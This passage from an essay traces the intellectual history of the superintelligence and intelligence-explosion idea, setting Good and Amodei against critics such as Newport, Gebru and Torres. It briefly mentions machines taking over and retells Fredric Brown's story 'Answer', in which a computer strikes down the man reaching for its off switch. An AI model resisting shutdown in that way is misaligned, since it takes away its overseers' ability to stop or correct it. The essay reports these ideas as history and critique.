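Amodei's plan also depends much more than Good's on what rivals do. Good's modest machines would have been useful to whoever built them, but a company that waits loses ground to competitors that don't. Amodei therefore wants a law, and cooperation between the United States and China on safety. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. By 1998 Good thought that this sort of competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, but Amodei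 is betting that it still allows a delay.

### The argument over where the idea came from

Some critics object to the whole tradition. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) calls self-improving AI a "trope" that futurists have been selling since the 1960s, and links to Good's paper. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

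The political theorist Apolline Taillandier borrowed the title of Yudkowsky's first essay, "Staring into the Singularity", for a 2021 study of the stories about the future told by transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race for general AI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism. They trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics.

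The history partly supports them. Yudkowsky, More and Hanson argued about the Singularity on the Extropians' email list, and Good hoped in his 1962 chapter that specially bred people might get past a limit that stopped the machines. But Good arrived at the idea of an intelligence explosion by thinking about computers and neurons, and his argument does not depend on the breeding programme. Cade and Solomonoff also arrived at the idea of a runaway, or of a loss of control, without the help of any movement.

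The comparison with religious prophecy also has some force, because the choice between immortality and extinction has a religious model. Koch began his review with Fredric Brown's story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers connect all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God", the machine replies, and it strikes down the man who reaches for the switch. In 1998, Vinge had voiced a similar suspicion about his own side.

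Defenders can correctly reply that where an argument came from does not settle whether it is true. That reply applies to Newport's remark about the 1960s, but not to his better objection, which is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that making language models larger will not be enough. Gebru and Torres also have an objection that does not depend on the idea's origin. They argue that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, and should build systems with a defined purpose instead.

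The origin of an idea matters when people have to take part of it on trust. Much of this tradition rests on personal estimates, such as the chance that a machine will turn out well, and people who have read the same books and want the same future may make the same errors. A company that forecasts superintelligence may also gain money and influence if people believe the forecast. These are good reasons to discount what the companies and their admirers predict, but not to doubt a proof that a computer has checked.
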